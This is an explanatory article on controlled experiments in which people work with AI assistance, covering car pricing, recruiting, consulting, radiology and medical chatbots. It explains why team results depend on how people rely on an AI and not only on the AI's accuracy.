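# Human-AI interaction experiments: why results depend on how people use an AI and not only on how accurate it is

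## What do these experiments compare?

Human-AI interaction experiments are controlled studies in which people do a task with an AI's help and researchers measure how good the result is. The task may be judging the price of a used car, answering an exam question, or deciding whether a set of symptoms calls for an ambulance. Test scores alone can be a poor basis for choosing an AI, because people who work with a very accurate system sometimes do worse than the system would alone, and people can get worse results with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one.

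### One decision, and one conversation

The simplest case is the AI-advised decision, in which an AI recommends and a person has the final say. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a cycle of four steps. A case arrives, the AI recommends an action and may be wrong, the person follows the recommendation or does something else, and an outcome comes back. The value of the outcome depends on the decision, on the best possible action (hidden until then) and on the resources used, such as time. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to place a patient in an expensive special outpatient programme, and a classifier advises her by predicting whether the patient will soon be back in hospital. The outcomes over many cases measure how well the doctor and classifier do together, and the doctor also learns from them when to trust the classifier.

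An experiment gives participants a task they can finish in a quarter of an hour. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people listings from a German used-car site, each with photographs, technical details and an asking price. Each listing came with advice that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, had produced beforehand. Each participant judged 16 listings, looking at each for at least 20 seconds before choosing "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers without seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right about exactly three in four.

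A chatbot changes the second step, because no recommendation appears until the user asks for one, and its quality depends on what the user typed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be involved and what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some of them had a chatbot and had to send it at least one message, with no upper limit. These users had to decide what to tell the model and what to ask next before they could decide whether to accept its answer. Bean and colleagues saw some users leave out symptoms and get poor replies from a model that would have solved the full case, and saw others ignore good replies.

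### The arms

Each group or condition in an experiment is called an arm. The usual three are people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. It included only experiments that reported all three arms, because the result of people using the AI (the team result) can be compared with people alone to see whether the AI helped, and with the AI alone to see whether the people helped.

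What it means to work "alone" depends on the experiment's design, for both people and AI. The control group of Bean and colleagues could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge, so the experiment compared chatbots with people's usual methods. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, to people, to two models (GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both since overtaken) and to people chatting with one of those models. When the model could answer only with a single letter, its score differed from its users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When it could reply freely and the researchers extracted the answer afterwards, the difference fell to 10 points. Some of the apparent gap between an AI and its users therefore comes from how the AI was tested.

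Researchers assign participants to arms at random. If participants could choose, those who picked the AI might be the keenest, the most hurried, or the ones already stuck, and any difference in results would mix the effect of the AI with differences between the people. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the arm. Chang and colleagues randomized the subject, the set of questions, the model, and whether participants had to try each question themselves before opening the chat. Trying first yields two answers from the same person to the same question, one without the AI and one with it, which gives a more precise estimate of what the AI changed. But a first attempt may alter how the person then uses the chatbot, so the researchers also ran an arm in which participants went straight to the chatbot.

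In AI policy, a trial that measures how access to an AI changes human performance is called a human uplift study. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running these studies. The paper calls the name a misnomer because access does not always raise performance and can lower it. Uplift studies also typically compare only a group with AI access to a control group. Such a study cannot show whether the people added anything unless researchers also test the AI alone on the same tasks.

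Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when people with an AI do better than people alone, and synergy when they do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with an earlier group's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. That is augmentation of 14 points but no synergy, since the AI alone did better. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but the accuracy of people using it differed by 21 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This is still a hypothesis, and people were much better at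 identifying birds to begin with.

Augmentation is easier to reach than synergy. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that a person working with a more accurate AI can improve simply by always following it, and then it is unclear why the person is there. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the AI cannot be used alone, so augmentation is the thing to measure. Elsewhere, most people who praise human-AI teams mean synergy, which they often call "complementarity". *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result complementarity when the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, impairment when the unaided person is the most accurate of the three, and automation when the AI is.

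### What the person does, and what the person believes

Reliance is whether a person follows, changes or rejects the AI's output, while trust is an attitude toward the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because many studies use the words interchangeably, although either can occur without the other. A clerk short of time may accept advice from a system she distrusts, and a confident specialist may overrule one he trusts. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same person can do both, so counting how often people follow the AI does not show how well they use it.

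How a user relies on an AI depends on their mental model, which is their set of beliefs about how the AI behaves. The important beliefs for decisions are about when the AI makes mistakes. For example, the doctor may believe that the classifier is reliable for elderly patients but less so for young ones. She will then be more likely to follow it for elderly patients and overrule it for young ones, whether or not her belief is correct.

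The last term is workflow, the order of steps by which a person and an AI reach a final answer, including who sees what and when. The person sees the AI's answer before forming their own in an AI-first workflow, and only afterwards in an AI-second workflow. Steyvers and Kumar also describe workflows in which the advice comes on request or after a delay. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two workflows across ten datasets and found that the choice can make a large difference. In one, people received the AI's judgement as advice, and they followed it in 34% of the cases where it was correct and contradicted their own. In the other, a person and the AI judged independently, and another person broke the tie when they disagreed. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was correct.

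### The accuracy equation

When a task has two possible answers, the AI's accuracy and users' reliance on it exactly determine the team's result. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and users follow it with probability *x* when it is right and override it with probability *y* when it is wrong.

A final answer can be correct in only two ways. Either the AI was right and the user followed it, which happens with probability *a* times *x*, or the AI was wrong and the user overrode it, which happens with probability (1 − *a*) times *y*. With two options, turning down the wrong one leaves the right one. The two routes never overlap, so their probabilities add:

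team accuracy = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*

A team with a less accurate AI can outperform a team with a more accurate one. Suppose one AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its users follow 80% of its correct answers and fix 30% of its errors. They get 72 of the 90 and 3 of the other 10 right, for a score of 75%. A second AI is right in only 75 of 100 cases, but its users follow 95% of its correct answers and fix 60% of its errors. They get about 71 of the 75 and 15 of the other 25 right, for a score of about 86%, which is about 11 points higher.

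Both examples are invented, but the equation also applies to real data. The table adds two of the four arms from the used-car experiment. In one, participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. In the other, they also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each verdict.

| | AI accuracy (*a*) | Follows when right (*x*) | Overrides when wrong (*y*) | Team accuracy |
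|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, strong AI | 90% | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Invented example, weaker AI | 75% | 95% | 60% | about 86% |
| Mishra and colleagues, verdict only | 75% | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Mishra and colleagues, full detail | 75% | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The participants with the fuller display were no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, which raised *x* by almost 10 points and lowered *y* by about 8. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the gain outweighed the loss. Both groups still scored well below the AI's own 75%. All four arms had the AI, so it is unknown whether either group did better than people judging cars unaided.

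A team beats its AI when it corrects more of the AI's errors than it introduces by rejecting the AI's correct answers. In the invented examples, users of the strong AI correct 3 errors per 100 cases and introduce 18, while users of the weaker AI correct 15 and introduce about 4. A very accurate AI is hard to beat because it leaves so few errors to correct. If users accept only 80% of the correct answers from a 90% accurate AI (*x* = 80%), they reach only 82% accuracy even if they catch every error. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, people who accept fewer than 80% of all recommendations from a 90% accurate AI cannot outperform it, however well they choose which to accept. Accepting a moderate share of recommendations does not help by itself. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong and accept 70% of what a 70% accurate AI recommends, they should expect to be right 58% of the time.

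The equation also gives the value of a better AI. Rearranged, it reads

team accuracy = *y* + *a*(*x* − *y*)

so that, with *x* and *y* fixed, each extra point of AI accuracy adds only (*x* − *y*) points to the team. The reason is easy to see in a single case. While the AI gets that case wrong, the team is right with probability *y*; once the AI gets it right, the team is right with probability *x*. For the users of the strong AI the difference is 0.5, and ten more points of accuracy would make the AI perfect and bring them five. They would then stand at 80%, still behind the team with the weaker AI. If *x* and *y* are equal, a better AI brings nothing at all, and if users are so suspicious that *y* exceeds *x*, it lowers the team's score.

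With more than two options, a user who overrides a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. The second term then needs a further factor, the probability that the user's replacement is correct. Suppose the questions have four options and users who reject a wrong answer pick at random among the other three. They then correct only a third as many of the AI's errors. The team with the strong AI drops to 73% and the team with the weaker AI to about 76%, so the weaker AI's team loses most of its lead. The ChatBench questions have four options and the medical scale has five levels, so *x* and *y* alone do not determine the results of experiments like these.

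*x* and *y* can also change when the AI changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) return to the doctor, who after a year with a 95% accurate classifier has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. For example, if she followed every correct recommendation from the old classifier and caught four in five of its errors, her decisions were right 99% of the time. If all the new classifier's errors are on patients for whom she no longer checks its recommendations, she catches none of them, and her accuracy falls to 98% even though the classifier is more accurate.

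## Does a more accurate AI give its users better results?

The example of the doctor and her new classifier is invented, so it doesn't show how often a better AI fails to help. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people in these experiments did better with an AI than without one, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

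### The pooled experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases and found 5,126 papers. They kept papers that described an original experiment in which a person and an AI worked on a task together. Each paper also had to report results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. Seventy-four papers qualified, containing 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or measures of success, so there were 370 comparisons (effect sizes) in total. When a paper gave a result only in a graph, the researchers requested the numbers and, if they got no reply, estimated them from the graph.

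The experiments scored people in different ways, such as accuracy, error or rated quality, so comparing them required a common unit, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative *g* means that people using the AI did worse than whatever they were compared with.

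| Experiments | People with the AI, compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Deciding between given options | the better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | the better of the two alone | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People stronger than the AI | the people alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
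| AI stronger than the people | the AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI stronger than the people | people alone | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people working without one. But results varied widely between experiments. In the comparisons with the better of the person or the AI working alone, about 98% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling participants, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system.

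The results depend partly on the task. On average, people using an AI to choose between given options did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, while people using one to create text or images did slightly better. The data support a difference between the two kinds of task, but the gain in creation tasks is uncertain, because only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from them and the confidence interval for their average includes zero. MIT Sloan's press office therefore overstated the result in *Humans and AI* (2024) when it described the creative collaborations as "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments both make the whole decision and the person then picks.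 Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work helps.

Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people were better than the AI, they did better with its help than either did alone, as in the bird experiment. When the AI was better, people using it did much worse than the AI alone, as in the fake-review experiment. Part of the reason may be that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. Another part is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and a person who overrules the AI is more often wrong to do so when the AI is the more accurate of the two.

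In the last row of the table, using the AI improved people's results over working unaided by 0.74 where the AI was stronger than the people, and by 0.46 where the people were stronger. Users gained more in experiments where the AI was relatively stronger, but they also fell further short of what the AI could do alone. However, these experiments used different tasks, and nobody assigned the stronger AIs at random.

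### Objections to the meta-analysis

Researchers may publish favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Vaccaro and colleagues tested for this bias and found clear signs of it in the comparison with people alone, but none in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone. The true benefit of having an AI is therefore probably smaller than 0.64, but they did not adjust that figure because the available corrections can overshoot. The −0.23 is more robust, as it stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when they left out any single effect size, experiment or paper.

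The experiments also varied in quality and design. Participants included doctors and online workers doing small paid tasks, and some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images while others used 15. The search for studies ended about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so few of the systems could have been modern chatbots. Every study had to test the AI and the people separately, so the sample leaves out tasks that one of them cannot do alone.

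One of the journal's reviewers raised a different problem, arguing in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that average accuracy is the wrong measure for high-stakes work. Hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, disastrous errors, and in software an error rate of 0.1% can be crippling. The reviewer had read an early version that covered only 25 papers, but the objection applies equally to the final version, which still mostly compares average scores. In reply, the researchers recommended measures that weight each error by how much harm it does.

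Another reviewer objected to the name "weak synergy" for cases where people with an AI do better than people alone, because by that standard using Google, Word or Photoshop would also count as synergy. The researchers renamed it "augmentation."

### Giving people a better or worse AI

To isolate the effect of accuracy, an experimenter has to vary it and keep the task the same. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) gave each of 135 online participants one of three image classifiers, whose accuracy was well below, about equal to or above that of humans. Each participant sorted 192 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", first alone and then after seeing the classifier's answer. On average, people improved with all three classifiers, including the one that was less accurate than they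 were. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at each picture twice, because no group took a second look without advice.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested the applicants' numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and they knew which they had. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

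On average, every group with an AI did better than the group without one, and the perfect AI helped most. But recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did better than those with the 85% accurate AI, and they also spent more time on each application and followed the AI's advice less often. Most of this difference came from the more experienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua had predicted such a reversal from a simple model. The recruiter sees the AI's signal and either follows it or makes the effort to find out the truth. She makes the effort only when the signal leaves her unsure. A more accurate AI leaves her unsure less often, so she catches a smaller share of its remaining errors. She makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because she checks everything, or with a perfect AI, because she doesn't need to check. Between these extremes, some mistakes get through. The model assumes that effort always uncovers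 the truth, but real recruiters were far less reliable, since those without an AI scored lowest.

The evidence for the reversal is also weaker than its fame suggests. Dell'Acqua measured accuracy in two ways, as right or wrong decisions and on a 10-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiter was. The 75% AI came out ahead on both, but the difference was statistically significant only on the 10-point scale, so the difference in right or wrong decisions could be due to chance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also quotes an inaccurate account of the result from a popular book by Ethan Mollick, in which recruiters with the good AI decide worse than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". In the experiment, even recruiters with the good AI did better than those with no AI.

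Inattention alone cannot explain a poor result either. A recruiter who accepts everything from an 85% accurate AI without checking is right 85% of the time. To score below that, she has to keep rejecting correct advice. Recruiters did reject correct advice, and even those with the perfect AI sometimes overruled it, which was always a mistake.

### The consultants

An AI's average accuracy can also hide large differences between tasks that look alike. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work with no AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with the same GPT-4 and a short training in prompting. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks the AI can and cannot do, which does not match what people find easy or hard.

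About half the consultants developed a new shoe, from first ideas to a press release, in 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well. Graders scored their work from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the training averaged 5.9. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Those who had scored in the lower half on a trial task gained most, but the upper half also gained. When design students with experience in footwear regraded all 18 tasks, the advantage for consultants with GPT-4 was slightly larger.

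The other half of the consultants had to tell a company which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but a few remarks in the interview notes changed the answer. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had the training. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Most AI users still found the right brand, so they were not simply copying GPT-4's answer.

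Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. This is a reason for caution about creative tasks, where ratings are often the only measure of quality, because higher ratings may partly reflect more polish.

The brand case is a single task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. It shows that access to an AI can make skilled people perform worse, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens at work. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, and the researchers expect individual tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve. When a task moves inside, the AI should start to help people with it instead of harming their work. Consultants will still have trouble with the tasks that remain outside, because those tasks look no different from the ones inside.

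### The radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that a strong AI gave specialists no benefit on average. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's estimated probability of each condition, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The researchers used the combined judgements of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answers, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI, a classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray.

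The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their diagnoses were on average no closer to the specialists' answers. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their diagnoses 4% closer to those answers.

Average performance stayed flat because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about and got worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal reasoner should never do worse after seeing an AI's estimate, because they can ignore it if it is uninformative.

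To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that the patient does not:

final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and "evidence from the AI" means only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the data, *d* was close to 1 and *b* was lower, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. That mistake alone would only have reduced the benefit. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 50%. The AI, responding to the same shadow, gives three-to-one evidence for disease. If she treats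 this as new evidence, she raises her estimate to 75%, although she has learned nothing new. Giving the AI too little weight would make this increase smaller but would not eliminate it.

The radiologists' unaided readings contained useful information that the AI's did not. A perfect combination of the two would have scored 0.88, slightly better than the AI's 0.85 alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

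### Where assistance clearly helps

More favourable evidence comes from an analysis of 43 clinical trials, reported by Knowable Magazine in 2026, which concluded that doctors find more polyps in colonoscopies when an AI assists them. The meta-analysis had to leave out this kind of task because the software cannot perform the examination alone. The software marks suspicious spots on the live video, and the doctor can check each one quickly. That may be why its advice works better here than a bare probability does on an X-ray. However, finding more polyps does not necessarily prevent more cancers.

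People with the most to gain from an AI's accuracy tend to get some of that benefit. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* summarises a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), which found that AI assistance made customer-support staff more productive. The gains went mainly to less skilled staff, and the most skilled gained almost nothing. This fits the consultants' results on the shoe tasks and the larger benefit that the meta-analysis found where the AI was stronger than its users.

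None of this conflicts with the gloomier findings, because most of these studies measure augmentation and not synergy.

### Should the person step aside?

If an AI does better alone than with a person using it, there is an obvious case for removing the person. The meta-analysis supports this on average scores for tasks where the AI is stronger, and most of the radiologists would have come closer to the specialists' answers by copying the AI. The reason to keep a person in such a process would have to be something specific that the person adds.

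One answer is that the person improves the result on some cases but not on others. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign X-rays, given the AI's estimate for each and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see the AI's estimate. Few went to a radiologist with AI assistance. The calculation supports leaving some cases to the AI and sometimes withholding the AI's estimate from the radiologist. If radiologists correctly combined their own opinion with the AI's, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance. These results are calculated from experimental data, and the study did not test this way of assigning cases in a hospital department.

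A less accurate partner can also be worth keeping if it makes different mistakes. The study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* covered more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate than either people or models alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. In the radiology experiment, one person tries to merge two opinions and does it poorly, but a different workflow can avoid that step.

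The journal's reviewer worried about rare disasters. Suppose an AI alone makes 3 errors in 100 cases, one of which does as much damage as 50 ordinary errors, and a person using it makes 5 errors, all ordinary. The AI alone is more accurate but does more than ten times the damage. This is a good argument for keeping a person involved only if the person catches the disastrous error, and experiments that report average accuracy can't show that. Recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time looking, which gives some reason for doubt. A hospital that keeps a doctor involved as a safeguard should test whether she catches planted serious errors.

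Sometimes users can't step aside and let the AI work alone. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbot's only description of the symptoms came from what users typed.

### When accuracy carries through

Users can become much less vigilant before a more accurate AI leaves them worse off. Suppose people doing a task with two options accept 90% of an AI's correct answers and catch half its errors. If the AI is 75% accurate, they score 80% by the accuracy equation. If the AI improves to 85% and they still accept 90% of its correct answers, they score below 80% only if they catch fewer than about a quarter of its errors. If they accepted every answer without checking, they would score 85%. Users risk doing worse when they check less carefully but still overrule the AI about as often as before.

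The benefit also depends on which cases the AI gets better at. If users already answered those cases correctly on their own, the improvement doesn't help them. If the cases were hard for them and the new AI gives a clear, correct answer, they will probably follow it, as the radiologists did when the AI nearly ruled out a condition. An upgrade that only moves the AI from a wrong answer to an uncertain right one may not change users' final decisions, since uncertain estimates were the ones that misled the radiologists.

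Today's models outperform their users on many more tasks than the systems of 2020 to 2023 did. If the old pattern holds, using a model will improve these users' results more than it did for participants in the pooled experiments, but their results will also fall further short of what the model would achieve alone.

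## Why do people get less from a chatbot than it can do alone?

In most of the pooled experiments, people saw a finished recommendation and only had to accept or reject it. In a conversation, the correct answer may never appear, or may appear among several wrong ones. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, the researchers kept the conversations and searched them to find where correct answers were lost.

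### Following the correct answer

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key. Every scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered, as a real patient would. For example, the scenario about a patient who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema also mentions that he is studying electrical engineering.

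Each participant answered at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 answers per arm between August and October 2024. Participants in three arms used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it replies. Newer models perform better than all three. When people in the control group searched the internet, they often ended up on the National Health Service (NHS) website. To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario 60 times, with the same questions participants answered.

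| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

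On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had the full scenario, and about 69% of the time when they had only what users told them. Users then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. About 26 percentage points were lost before or during the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. The second loss may be even larger, because some users may have named a condition they thought of on their own.

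The model that did best alone did not do best in conversation. Llama 3 was nearly perfect when given the full scenario, but Command R+, the weakest of the three on that test, mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to users. Yet people using Command R+ named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support choosing a chatbot by its solo score.

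The control group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did, with odds 1.76 times as high. At those odds, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would. The control group was also better at naming the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags".

The chatbots made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the right action, which was 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models were also much less reliable at choosing an action, and users of Llama 3 did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Chatbot users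 often chose the wrong level of care, but people with a search engine did so about equally often.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the key, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while the chatbots mentioned 2.21 per conversation. Some of the second loss therefore comes from short lists rather than bad choices. The question about what to do has only one right answer, so list length can't affect the score, and users of GPT-4o and Command R+ still did worse on it than the models alone.

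### What users leave out

To see why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but the other nine did not. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

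One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about the pain but not its location, severity or frequency. All three details point towards gallstones, and all three were in the text the participant had just read. People without medical training do not know which details distinguish one illness from another, so doctors ask for them.

In one pair of transcripts, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed. The first user left out an important fact, but GPT-4o's advice was still a serious mistake, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it began.

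The models made other errors that had little to do with missing symptoms. Two replies focused on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. One chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes corrected such errors. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the correct conclusion.

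### What users fail to pick out

The doctors' list included 34% of the conditions that the chatbots mentioned and 38.7% of the conditions that users put in their final answers. Users would have matched the first figure by picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions, so their own judgement improved the selection very little.

The transcripts give some idea of how users chose. Two users seem to have treated the chatbot like a person and judged it by its manner, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else. One user was more careful and held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

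The chatbots' replies were also part of the problem, because they were often hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients about how soon to seek care, describes replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Each part may be medically sound, but a worried reader can take the whole reply as a reason either to stay at home or to call an ambulance. When the user's message is vague, a few well-chosen questions and a short safety warning may be better than a long answer.

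### The same losses on exam questions

Medical scenarios are an awkward test because several conditions can count as correct. The same two losses appear in ChatBench, an experiment in which Chang and colleagues gave people a chatbot and multiple-choice questions with one right answer each.

A benchmark score predicts what users will achieve only if they type in the question more or less as it stands, receive an answer and submit it. Only 34% of the conversations went that way. Chang and colleagues then looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong even though GPT-4o had answered it correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of these conversations, but the user chose something else. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question.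 Many users asked a related question and left out something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

In this multiple-choice experiment, more of the loss in accuracy occurred before the chatbot answered, while in the medical trial more of it occurred afterwards. The format probably explains much of the difference. A user with four options can match the chatbot's answer to one of them, but a patient who receives several possible illnesses has to choose between them.

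Users could also get better answers from a model than the benchmark did. Chang and colleagues examined questions that the model almost always got wrong alone but that users answered correctly with its help. In nearly half of these conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer, so the user's wording, or the exchange that followed, worked better than the original question. Overall, people who had first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Most of them benefited from the chatbot, even though users of GPT-4o usually scored below GPT-4o alone.

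These gains and losses shrink the difference between a strong model and a weak one. Working alone, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points. The difference was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried each question first. A company that picked the larger model for its 25-point lead would gain much less than it expected, and might prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device.

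The benchmark was also poor at predicting which questions users would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). If users had simply reproduced the model's performance, the correlation would have been around 0.9.

### Why exams did not predict the medical results

Bean and colleagues checked whether a medical exam would have predicted their results. They used the 236 questions from MedQA, a large set of medical licensing exam questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. The models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%. But the exam scores had almost no relationship to how well users did on the same topics. In several cases, users scored below 20% with a model that had scored above 80% on the exam.

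In a medical exam question, the examiner has already chosen the relevant symptoms and described them in medical language, which patients find difficult to do themselves. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first vague complaint and a case written up this way the "preformulation gap". A high exam score is good evidence that a model knows medicine, but no evidence that it can get the facts it needs from someone who does not know which ones matter.

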